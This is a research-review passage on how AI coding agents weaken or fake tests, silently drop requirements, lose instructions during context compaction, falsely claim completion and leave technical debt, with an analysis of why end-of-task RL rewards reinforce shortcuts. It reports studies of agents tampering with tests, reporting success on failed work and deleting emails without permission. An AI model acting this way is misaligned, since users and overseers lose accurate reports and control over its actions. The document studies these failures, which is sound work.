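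The Java study confirmed that agents add tests more often and modify or delete them less often. It also found that only 6.4% of the test methods that agents added had no oracle, compared with 10.6% for people. Most of the gap between that 6.4% and the 80.2% in *All Smoke, No Alarm* probably comes from what the researchers counted. The Java study looked at whole new test methods and accepted any assertion, including `> 0`, whereas *All Smoke, No Alarm* looked at the added lines in each file and required a strong one. Neither figure measures how many tests would catch a real fault.

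Leith tested this more directly. His main example is Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote over several weeks, deciding for itself when to add most of the tests. For tests added alongside a code change, he undid the change and checked whether the tests failed. In Extractor, 96.6% of them did, compared with 97.7% in Django and 95.4% in the data-analysis library Pandas, whose tests are mostly human-written. The tests also caught similar shares of planted faults. This is good evidence that a recent model can write tests as sensitive as those of respected projects, though it rests mainly on one tool. We can infer little from it about what an agent does when an existing test keeps it from finishing a task.

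The few tests that still passed when the change was undone mostly had loose oracles, though in one case nobody had loosened the test. A commit in Extractor replaced a broad rule for recognising a type of data structure with a stricter one, but the example in the test happened to satisfy both rules, so the test passed with either version of the code.

Weak tests can also result from poor information. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents wrote tests from a description of what a program should do. In one comparison, Sol's mutation score was 25.5% with the benchmark's detailed specification but 4.0% with the developers' own, often incomplete, documentation. A new test that checks little therefore does not prove that an agent made it weak on purpose.

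### Evidence of deliberate weakening

In laboratory experiments, agents do edit tests to make them pass. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did so on repository tasks that Zhong and colleagues gave them, but those tasks were contradictory and had no honest solution.

*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) offers a less artificial case. Researchers at the company Code Metal removed the human-written tests from real projects and asked agents to write new ones. On average, the agents' suites killed more mutants than the human ones, though their lead was smaller on large projects and came partly from writing many more tests.

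They then read the records of 675 runs by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. In 75 runs (11.1%), the finished tests contained a faulty oracle. Some tests required behaviour that the agent had recognised as wrong, others accepted whatever the code returned for malformed input, and others had assertions that the agent had weakened until they no longer checked the intended property. Requiring behaviour known to be wrong is a shortcut by this report's definition, but the researchers don't say how many of the 75 runs were of each kind. The agents were also writing new tests rather than altering a project's existing ones.

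No one seems to have counted loosened assertions in agents' real pull requests. The closest figure is the October Java study's count of modified tests that had an explicit oracle before the pull request and none after it. These made up 0.79% of the tests that agents modified (458 tests) and 0.49% of those that people modified (1,658 tests).

Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data do not show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers, despite the 60% difference. The losses were concentrated in a few projects, and the statistical model estimated the opposite effect for a typical project. Some losses may also be harmless, because a test loses its own assertion when a programmer moves that assertion into a shared helper function.

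The count would also miss the shop's loosened test, because it still has an assertion. The study would record that edit as one assertion removed and one added, just as it would if the agent had made the check stricter. Agents and people removed or rewrote assertions at almost the same rate, in about 14% of the tests they modified. To find out how many of those edits loosened a check, someone would have to compare a sample of them with the requirements.

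## Requirements dropped without notice

Special-cased code and loosened tests leave lines that a reviewer could spot. A silent omission, in which an agent fails to write part of what the user asked for and doesn't mention it, leaves no such lines. It is a shortcut if the agent knew about the gap and an honest mistake if the agent had lost track of the requirement, but the user gets the same incomplete program either way.

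Suppose the cable-clip shop wants to let business customers place many orders at once. The owner asks an agent for a feature that reads a spreadsheet of orders, prices each one, and skips any order already in the system so that nobody pays twice. The agent writes code that reads the spreadsheet and prices the orders, but none that checks for repeated orders, and all the tests pass.

If the agent had reported the gap, the omission would have been disclosed, and the owner could have held the feature back. If the owner had written only "deal with repeat orders", the request would have been ambiguous, because the agent could reasonably have skipped them or asked the customer to confirm. An agent that skipped every order from a returning customer would have misread a clear request, and the shop would probably have heard within days from people whose clips never arrived.

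These cases are harder to separate in real work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 logged sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 27% of the episodes the agent had misread what the developer wanted, but in 44% of those misreadings the developer had left an important gap in the request. For example, agents took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages.

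### Three classes of requirement

Requirements can be stated and tested, stated but untested, or implied. Implied requirements are those a competent programmer would expect without being told, such as reasonable speed, basic security, compatibility with existing systems and sensible error handling. The shop's upload feature has all three kinds.

| Requirement | Class | When someone notices it is missing |
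|---|---|---|
| Apply the right discount to each order | Stated and tested | A test fails before the merge |
| Skip orders already in the system | Stated but untested | A customer uploads the same file twice |
| Process 20,000 orders without stalling | Implied | The first very large customer signs up |

If the agent forgets the discount, a test fails. The requirement about repeated orders appears only in the owner's message, so no test will fail if the agent forgets it. The speed requirement isn't written down anywhere, so the agent has to think of it on its own. The command suggestions in the qutebrowser patch were another untested requirement.

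Agents also do worse as requirements accumulate. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Dente and colleagues, who kept the description of a program's interface fixed and added rules about its internal structure. Performance fell by 30 percentage points on average across 80 tasks and seven models. Dropped requirements may not explain the whole drop, because extra rules also make a program harder to write.

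### An export that works until the table grows

Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped* documents an implied requirement that went missing. The author asked five models to write a function that copies a table from a PostgreSQL database into a CSV file, a plain-text spreadsheet. The function included this line:

```python
rows = cursor.fetchall()
```

The program loads the whole table into memory before it writes anything to the file. With rows of about 1 KB each, a test table of 1,000 rows needs about 1 MB, so an ordinary test would pass. A table of 500 million rows, which a busy company might build up over several years, needs about 500 GB. Most servers would run out of memory and stop the program before it wrote any rows.

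The models were then asked to review their own code. Across 3,000 trials on ten patterns of this kind, the reviews caught only 13% of the serious failures that appear in deployment. In one review, a model praised the export for reading rows one at a time, which it doesn't do. When asked what would happen with 500 million rows, the models worked out the memory needed and recommended the correct fix. Direct questions like this exposed the problem every time.

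The models evidently knew enough to meet the requirement. But a question about 500 million rows almost reveals the answer, and a user who can ask it has already thought of the requirement. The test was also run by a single blogger, with no human programmers for comparison.

### Instructions lost in long sessions

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches the limit, many agents use compaction, in which a model summarises the work so far and the agent continues from the summary. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found this method in Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. Only Gemini CLI checked its summary for lost information.

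*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what the summaries leave out. In one experiment, agents had to recreate two command-line file managers from the finished programs and their documentation. The instructions included three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the original program. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

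However, early compaction barely changed the test scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models could reread their code on disk, but the rules had existed only in the conversation. A good score therefore doesn't show that the agent still had all its instructions. The researchers also triggered compaction much earlier than most agents do, so an ordinary session with these models would probably be compacted fewer times.

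In logs of real coding sessions, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, such as "don't change the payment code", about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

An agent may still follow a rule that is missing from the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether losing a rule leads to breaking it, using an email agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until instructed. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

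Compaction preserved the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents then made unauthorised deletions in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), which is fairly strong evidence that losing the instruction caused most of the deletions. Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

The same study took 126 constraints from real GitHub issues and checked whether they survived when records of agents working on those issues were summarised. No summarising method kept more than 28.6%. The loss was much larger than Salle and colleagues found after one compaction, perhaps because most of the summarising models were smaller and the constraints were less prominent.

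An agent can also neglect an instruction that is still in its context. Salle and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models make less use of material in the middle of a long input. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, lost context explained only 4.3% of the episodes, while 36.5% involved a clear instruction that the agent received but didn't follow. Those sessions were mostly short, with a median of three to five user messages. The logs also include only problems that the developer noticed, so they can't show how often an agent dropped an instruction without the developer noticing.

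### Stubs, fallbacks and smaller tasks

A requirement can also disappear because the agent couldn't meet it. Suppose the shop's owner asks for delivery prices from a courier's online service, which rejects the agent's requests because the agent has no password for it. The agent could write this:

```python
def delivery_cost(zip_code, weight):
    try:
        return courier.quote(zip_code, weight)
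    except Exception:
        return 5.99
```

A test that expects a positive price will pass. If nobody sets up the courier password on the live site either, every customer will pay $5.99 for shipping, including one who orders 5,000 clips. A flat fee is a sensible backup if the owner has agreed to it, but here it hides that the connection to the courier has never worked. A stub that always returned 5.99 would do the same damage but be easier to spot, because it wouldn't contain a convincing call to the courier.

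After several failed attempts, an agent may instead settle for part of the task. If the spreadsheet reader keeps failing on files from one program, the agent can leave those files unsupported and call the feature finished. Guo and colleagues tested how agents respond to broken tools and missing files. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) says those agents concealed the obstacle and reported success.

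Smyth and colleagues found that agents narrow a task even when nothing prevents them from completing it. They asked agents running twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and explain what they had covered. All the files fitted within the models' context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read.

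### Reports that claim completion

When an agent narrows its task, the omission is silent only if the agent doesn't disclose it. Smyth and colleagues compared each agent's final report with the record of what the agent had read, so they didn't have to guess at its intentions. They had also planted defects in the files.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
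| Admitted that its review was partial | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 213 | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew that someone still had to look. More capable models disclosed gaps no more often than weaker ones from the same developer. When agents had to delegate some of the reading to other agents, they more often opened every file, but 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete didn't disclose the gap.

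The researchers designed the tasks to make thorough reading difficult, so these rates won't apply to all agent work. The agents were also reviewing code rather than writing it. An agent that hasn't opened a file can still write a correct change elsewhere, although it may miss a requirement in that file.

False claims of success also occur in tests where a program checks the outcome. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, of which 1,730 ended in failure. The agent claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, for instance by announcing a refund that wasn't in the database. About 6% of all the conversations contained a false claim of success.

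In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the rate was only 3% of failures. It may be harder to declare success to a customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work, but one set of tasks isn't enough to show that this caused the lower rate.

Advani also studied coding agents working with personal apps such as email and shopping. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work, it recorded success in 75.8%. The models were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

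In the logs Tang and colleagues studied, an agent misreported its own work in 22.6% of the episodes. In over a quarter of those, or roughly 1,000 episodes, the agent had also violated an explicit instruction, sometimes while reporting that it had complied. The developers caught all of these.

### Pull requests that describe missing code

When an agent opens a pull request, it usually writes the description that reviewers read first. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests from AIDev. Their program scored each pull request on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task.

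The program found a serious mismatch in 406 pull requests (1.7%). The researchers also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by hand. The most common problem, in 45.4% of them, was a description of changes the agent hadn't made. In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes the agent had made.

Maintainers merged 115 of the 406 pull requests with a serious mismatch (28.3%), compared with 80.0% of the others. Those 115 made up about 0.6% of everything merged. Many of the unmerged ones may have been easy to reject. GitHub Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406, and maintainers merged eight of those. The researchers advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any changes, which suggests that some described work the agent had never started.

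*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports more favourable results for agents. On one measure of how closely a pull request's description matches its code in meaning, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93.

Neither method would be likely to catch the shop's missing check. A description of the upload feature that falsely said it skipped repeated orders would still have a suitable length, refer to the right files and closely match the code in subject. Gong and colleagues' program found only 55% of the mismatches that the researchers identified by hand in a validation sample. The 1.7% is therefore a poor guide to how often agents claim to have met a requirement they dropped.

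### Why omissions surface late

Reviewers mostly read the lines that a pull request adds or removes, so they can easily miss a requirement that was never implemented. To notice that the upload feature never checks for repeated orders, a reviewer has to remember the request and look for the missing check. Many agents' pull requests may get no human review at all. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of them have no recorded human review.

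After the merge, the program works for everyone who doesn't need the missing behaviour. Someone may notice a missing button on the first day, but if the program doesn't check, for example, who is allowed to open an invoice, that may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, because ordinary customers have no reason to try opening each other's invoices.

Sometimes a missing behaviour matters only after something else changes. Vagabond Research also asked the models for a program that runs scheduled jobs, such as sending daily emails and processing payments. The code prevented clashes within one copy of the program but didn't stop a second copy from doing the same jobs. A shop could run it on one server for years without trouble. If the shop then added a second server to handle more visitors, customers would get every email twice, and some would pay twice. The engineers would probably suspect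 the new server first. Even after they understood the problem, they would have no faulty line to trace back to the agent's commit.

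## Technical debt left behind by coding agents

Technical debt means design or code choices that save effort now but make later changes harder or riskier. Unlike a latent defect, it can exist in code that has no faults. It may never cause a failure, especially if nobody changes the code again, but it makes future defects more likely.

### One rule in three places

Suppose an agent writes a correct discount rule for the cable-clip shop. The shop needs the rule at checkout, in the quotes it emails to customers and in the spreadsheet upload. The agent writes the rule again in each place instead of calling one shared function. All three copies are right, so the code has no defect. A year later the owner cuts the discount on orders of 50 to 199 clips from 10% to 5%. A programmer updates the checkout and the quotes but doesn't know about the upload, which still applies the 10% discount.

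| Where the rule appears | Price of 120 clips before the change | Price after the change | Correct new price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | $432 | $456 | $456 |
| Emailed quotes | $432 | $456 | $456 |
| Spreadsheet upload | $432 | $432 | $456 |

Business customers now pay $24 too little, and they are unlikely to complain. The defect dates from the second change, so the discovery lag starts then, not when the agent copied the rule. But whoever repairs it will edit a line that the agent wrote a year earlier, which was correct at the time. The three copies would have caused no harm if the owner had never changed the discount.

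Copying the rule isn't a shortcut, because the owner asked for correct prices and got them. It would be a shortcut if the owner had asked for a single shared rule and the agent had knowingly ignored that request.

### Warnings in AI-written commits

Researchers can look for debt in thousands of projects at once using static analysis, in which a program reads code without running it and flags any part that matches a known bad pattern. Liu and colleagues, whose study supplied the librealsense and firecrawl cases, searched GitHub for commits whose records name an AI tool, for example as the author or in a "co-authored-by" line. They analysed 302,600 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin, from 6,299 public repositories with at least 100 stars each.

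For each commit, they ran the same analysis tools on the changed files before and after the commit. They covered only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and left out test files. Because edits can shift the line numbers of existing warnings, they matched warnings between versions by rule, message and approximate position. They counted a warning as introduced if it had no match in the earlier version and was on a line the commit had changed. They found 484,366 introduced warnings.

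| Type of issue | Introduced | Share | Most common example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell | 432,748 | 89.3% | Catching every kind of error at once (41,374) |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | Using an undefined name (23,856) |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | Building a file path in a way that could expose other files (8,677) |

A code smell is a sign that code will be hard to understand or change. Most smells have little to do with latent defects, but the most common one can hide failures, as in the ArchiveBox case.

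Only 9.1% of the AI commits added any warnings, and those that did added about 17 each on average. The share ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, though the difference may come from the work people give each tool.

### Why a warning is not a bug

In the document editor Stirling-PDF, Claude created a variable called `filename` and never used it. The program worked as before, and a maintainer deleted the variable the next day. Liu and colleagues' count includes both this unused variable and a bug in librealsense, where Copilot's use of an undefined constant stopped a script from running.

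In a project called hysteria2, Copilot wrote code that passed a command to the operating system's shell, which would let an attacker add commands if any of the text came from a user. None of it did, so nobody could exploit the code as it stood, but a later programmer could have added user input without noticing the danger. Someone removed the risky setting before that happened. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot put a table name supplied by the user straight into a database query. That may have been exploitable from the start, and it stayed for several weeks. Both count as security issues, but only the second looks like a defect.

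The tools also raise false alarms. When Liu and colleagues checked 99 warnings by hand, 85.9% were real issues. If that sample is typical, roughly 68,000 of the 484,366 warnings are false alarms.

A warning is even weaker evidence of a shortcut. The tools match patterns in the code without information about the task, its tests or the agent's reasoning. People trigger the same warnings, and earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues found that code smells in human projects arise during normal development and can remain for a long time. The study has no human comparison because programmers often use AI without leaving a trace, so the researchers couldn't assemble a reliable set of human-only commits.

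Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to take issues that people fixed before 2021, give agents the code as it stood before each fix, and compare the two solutions using static analysis. They have published the design and hypotheses but no results yet, so the title describes what they expect to find.

### How long the warnings last

Liu and colleagues then looked for each introduced warning in the latest revision of its repository. They followed the file through any renaming, ran the tools on it again and looked for a warning from the same rule with similar code around it. Of the 464,900 warnings they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there.

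| Age of the warning | Still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

If maintainers cleared these warnings at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest would remain. The flat pattern suggests that most warnings that disappear do so within three months, and that those that last longer tend to stay. This is tentative, because the four groups come from different periods and partly from different projects.

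The study also counts a warning as resolved if someone deletes or rewrites the file, even if nobody fixed the problem. The researchers scanned every branch of each repository, including work that may never have been merged, and a warning on an abandoned branch would probably count as resolved too. The matching program sometimes lost track of warnings that were still present. Correcting for the errors it made in the hand-checked sample would raise the 22.7% to about 24%.

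None of these times is a discovery lag, because a team may have known about a warning all along and decided to leave it.

AI commits also remove old warnings. They fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069. That difference is too small to show whether they reduce smells overall, partly because the rule for counting fixes is looser than the rule for counting new warnings. A new warning must be on a changed line, but an old one counts as fixed if it has no match after the commit. Deleting a messy function therefore counts as a fix, and so might moving a warning too far for the matching program to recognise it. AI commits introduced more correctness and security issues than they fixed, with about 1.5 new security issues for every one removed, even though the looser rule favours them there too.

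### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had no Cursor settings file. (Some papers, including Liu and colleagues', give the number of adopters as 807.) The study dated each adoption from the first appearance of that file. The comparison was used to estimate whether a project ends up worse off than it would have been without AI, which counting warnings commit by commit doesn't show.

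Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changes over the same months. If warnings rise by 32% in the projects with Cursor and by 10% in the others, the estimated effect of Cursor is 20%, because 1.32 divided by 1.10 is 1.20. This estimate is reasonable only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without Cursor. The two groups followed similar paths before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

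In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. After two months that gain had disappeared. Static analysis warnings rose by 30.3% on average and stayed up, as did code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, which rose by 41.6%. (The paper's discussion section puts the rise in complexity at 25%, which doesn't match its own results.)

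Much of this increase came from codebase growth, since larger programs contain more warnings. When He and colleagues accounted for codebase size in a second model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. That 9% is better evidence that Cursor made code harder to maintain, though the 30.3% increase in warnings is closer to how much more a team has to check.

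The second model also linked debt to slower work, since projects whose complexity rose tended to add fewer lines the following month. According to the paper, doubling complexity cuts the lines added by 64.5%, but its reported coefficient seems to imply about 40%. A team might also add fewer lines because it has started cleaning up its code. He and colleagues doubt that debt explains the whole slowdown, because complexity would have had to triple to cancel out Cursor's boost. They think many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

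The study found no significant change in duplicated code, but its tool usually counts a block as duplicated only if it repeats at least ten statements or 100 tokens (words and symbols). It would miss the shop's three copies of a short discount rule.

Most of these projects adopted Cursor when its agent features were new or not yet available, so the results may not hold for the agents of 2026. He and his colleagues also couldn't see how much each team used Cursor. The rise in warnings and complexity was larger in projects where Cursor's users wrote most of the code, which makes it less likely to be a coincidence.

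### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent builds repeatedly on its own code, whereas real projects mix the work of many people and tools. The benchmark has 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of the earlier conversation.

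One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. Later checkpoints add support for JavaScript and C++, then the ability to search for patterns in a program's structure, then automatic corrections, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose the design. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint.

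Each checkpoint's tests are hidden and include the tests from all earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% not counting the tests from earlier checkpoints. No model completed a whole problem without failing a test. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later ones may do better.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured two kinds of debt. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of separate paths through a function. To calculate the share, they weight each function by its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its length in lines.

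Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, which scores 16 × 10 = 160. Its four other functions each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, so they score 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 80 in total. Erosion is 160 / 240, or 67%, close to the agents' average of 68%. If the agent adds the next feature by putting more branches into the large function, erosion goes up. Claude Opus 4.7 did this on one problem, where the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints.

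Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The agents' code averaged 68% erosion and 44% verbosity, compared with 34% and 19% in 473 human-maintained Python repositories. Erosion rose over time in 53% of those repositories.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The researchers based their list of wasteful patterns partly on code that agents had written, so it detects agents' habits better than people's. The agents were also building new programs, one feature after another, with no instruction to tidy up, while the history of an established project includes small repairs and clean-ups. The gap is probably too large to be due entirely to the method, but twice the erosion doesn't mean that agents would do twice the damage in a well-run project.

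It is also unclear how much the debt harmed the agents' later work. The share of checkpoints where they passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost per checkpoint more than doubled, but later checkpoints may just be harder. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid verbose and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion were the main cause of failure, that share should have risen.

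### When other people take over the code

The most direct way to measure technical debt is to give the code to someone else and see how long the next change takes. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant and others without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the finished programs to new participants, who had to extend them without AI.

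The second group took about as long on the AI-assisted programs as on the others and produced code of similar quality, with no statistically significant difference in either. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower for AI users, so they seem to have saved time without creating extra work for the next developer.

This is the best evidence that AI help need not leave debt behind, because the new developers were randomly assigned the code they inherited, which rules out many of the alternative explanations that weaken the GitHub studies. The researchers also timed the developers' work instead of counting warnings. Borg's employer, CodeScene, sells the tool that scored the code's quality, but that does not affect the completion times.

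The experiment is good evidence about supervised assistance but weak evidence about delegated work. It took place in late 2024, largely before coding agents, and its participants could reject or rewrite what the assistant suggested, whereas an agent may write a whole feature before anyone reads it. Each program also went through only one round of extension, so the experiment could easily miss debt that builds up over years. For example, a copied rule is easy to find in a small application and may not need changing in the first round.

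### When agents do the later maintenance

Technical debt may matter less if agents also do the later maintenance, because an agent can read a long function in seconds and search a whole repository for copies of a rule. Two experiments have tested whether agents still do worse on code that an agent wrote.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used existing benchmarks of real repository tasks. They removed the bodies of the functions each task involved, asked an agent to rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed all the existing tests. An agent then attempted the original task twice, once on the agent's version and once on the human one.

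The four models usually did worse on agent code. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% of tasks solved on one benchmark. In a few combinations of model and benchmark, the models did as well or better on agent code. Across all the models, 454 attempts succeeded on only one version, and 64.3% of those succeeded on the human version. The projects are public, so the models may have seen the human versions in training, which could account for some of the gap.

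Standard measures of complexity and length mostly failed to predict which version would cause trouble. Small differences in how the code validated input and handled errors were better predictors. These differences affect what the program does, and the existing tests had not detected them. Some of the gap may therefore come from latent defects in the agent code, not from code that is hard to work with.

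Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated the two explanations more directly. They assembled 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once building on the developers' earlier changes and once on its own. The agent could not see the tests, so it could finish a change without knowing that it had left something broken.

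The agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when Pan and colleagues also required all the earlier tests to pass. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of the attempts that began from one of these ended with every test passing.

In one sequence of tasks on unidiff, a Python library, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash first wrote code for splitting the input into lines that failed the hidden tests. It reused that logic on the second task and failed again, but it solved the second task when it started from the developers' code.

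The agents' disadvantage when working on their own code disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task. They then did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. In these sequences, inherited defects caused the agents trouble, but the style and structure of their code did not measurably hurt their performance.

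The projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' own version of a typical change touched only 17 lines. Little debt can build up over three changes of that size. The agent code that passed every test may also have come from the simplest changes, which would have left the least debt. The result is therefore much better evidence about the next few changes than about the fiftieth, and it is not evidence about how a person would cope with the same code.

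An agent changing the shop's copied rule could still miss a copy. If the checkout multiplies by 0.90 and the upload subtracts a tenth, a search for "0.90" will find only the checkout's copy. On present evidence, a shop that leaves its maintenance to agents should worry less about how tidy the three copies are than about having a test that fails when the upload and checkout prices differ.

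## Why rewards given at the end of a task miss later defects

Developers train many coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), contrasts this with training a model to imitate a fixed set of expert examples. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from running tests once the agent stops. The training program computes this end-of-episode reward only once, so a defect that surfaces a month later can't lower it, whether the defect began as a shortcut or an honest mistake.

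### From an attempt to an update

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, describe how they build such tasks from real pull requests. They separate a merged change into the fix and its tests, and return the repository to its state before the fix. They then check that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Training on a task goes like this:

1. The agent receives a description of the problem and its own copy of the repository.
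2. It reads, edits and runs code until it submits its work or reaches a limit.
3. A script runs the tests on the final code and reports a pass or a fail.
4. The training program turns the results into scores and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose it makes eight attempts at the cable-clip shop's pricing function, with 1 point for a pass and 0 for a fail. Three attempts contain the correct discount rule and pass, two return stored answers and pass, and three fail. The average is 5/8, or 0.625. Each passing attempt scores 0.375 above average, so the update makes its steps more likely, while each failed attempt scores 0.625 below, so its steps become less likely. The update therefore reinforces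 the two attempts that return stored answers as strongly as the three correct ones.

In outline, the update is:

```
sum over attempts of
    (score - average score) × (change in weights that makes the attempt more likely)
```

This sum does not include later losses. If the stored answers would overcharge a customer by $48, the overcharge affects the update only if someone first subtracts it from the score. In a simulated task, the overcharge never happens, because the agent's copy of the repository has no customers.

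Tests are still a sensible basis for a reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), another survey, describes running the code as the most faithful reward for generating a program from a description, but notes that the feedback is often sparse. A single pass or fail result may be the only feedback for hundreds of steps.

### When a shortcut scores higher

Suppose honest work passes with probability *a* and costs effort *c_h*, while a shortcut passes with probability *b* and costs effort *c_s*. If a pass is worth 1 point and effort is measured in the same points, the shortcut scores higher on average when:

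```
b - c_s > a - c_h
```

With *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.9 and an effort saving of 0.1, the shortcut is ahead by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 points. A plain pass-or-fail reward does not depend on effort, so under it the shortcut is ahead only if it passes more often. Effort affects the reward when the developer penalises long attempts.

Now suppose a check catches the shortcut before scoring with probability *d*, and the developer subtracts a penalty each time. Honest work scores higher only if:

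```
penalty > ((b - a) + (c_h - c_s)) / d
```

If the check catches one shortcut in five, the penalty must exceed 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 points. Cancelling the point for passing removes at most 1 point, so the shortcut would still earn more on average.

The chance of catching a shortcut also depends on how long the developer waits. If defects surface at a constant rate, the share found during that wait is *d* = 1 − exp(−rate × wait). For defects that take 10 days to surface on average, the rate is 0.1 a day. A developer who waits one day finds 9.5% of them, so the penalty must exceed about 3.15.

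| Wait before scoring | Penalty needed if defects surface after 10 days on average | Penalty needed if they surface after 100 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72 | 720 |
| 1 day | 3.15 | 30.2 |
| 10 days | 0.47 | 3.15 |
| 30 days | 0.32 | 1.16 |

A developer could set a huge penalty and score at once, but the penalty would also fall on honest work that the check wrongly flags. If the one-day check flags 5% of honest attempts, the penalty has to rise to 0.3 / (0.095 − 0.05), or about 6.6. If the check flags honest work as often as shortcuts, no penalty is large enough.

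Attempts that use shortcuts don't always pass more often. The Qwen Team reviewed one model's training attempts after removing several known ways to cheat. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed, compared with 47.3% of those that tampered with the tests' expected results and 51.6% of those that fitted the code too closely to the visible tests. Looking up an existing solution was the only shortcut clearly associated with success, with a pass rate of 72.3%. These figures could understate the advantage of shortcuts, since a model may use them mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail.

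A contractor who earns a fee for each closed ticket faces the same inequality. A quick patch closes the ticket, and if the bug comes back as a new ticket, the contractor may earn a second fee. But the client can hold back part of the money for three months, and colleagues remember who wrote what. The contractor can anticipate these consequences, whereas reinforcement learning changes a model only through the scores it receives.

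### Scoring the work later

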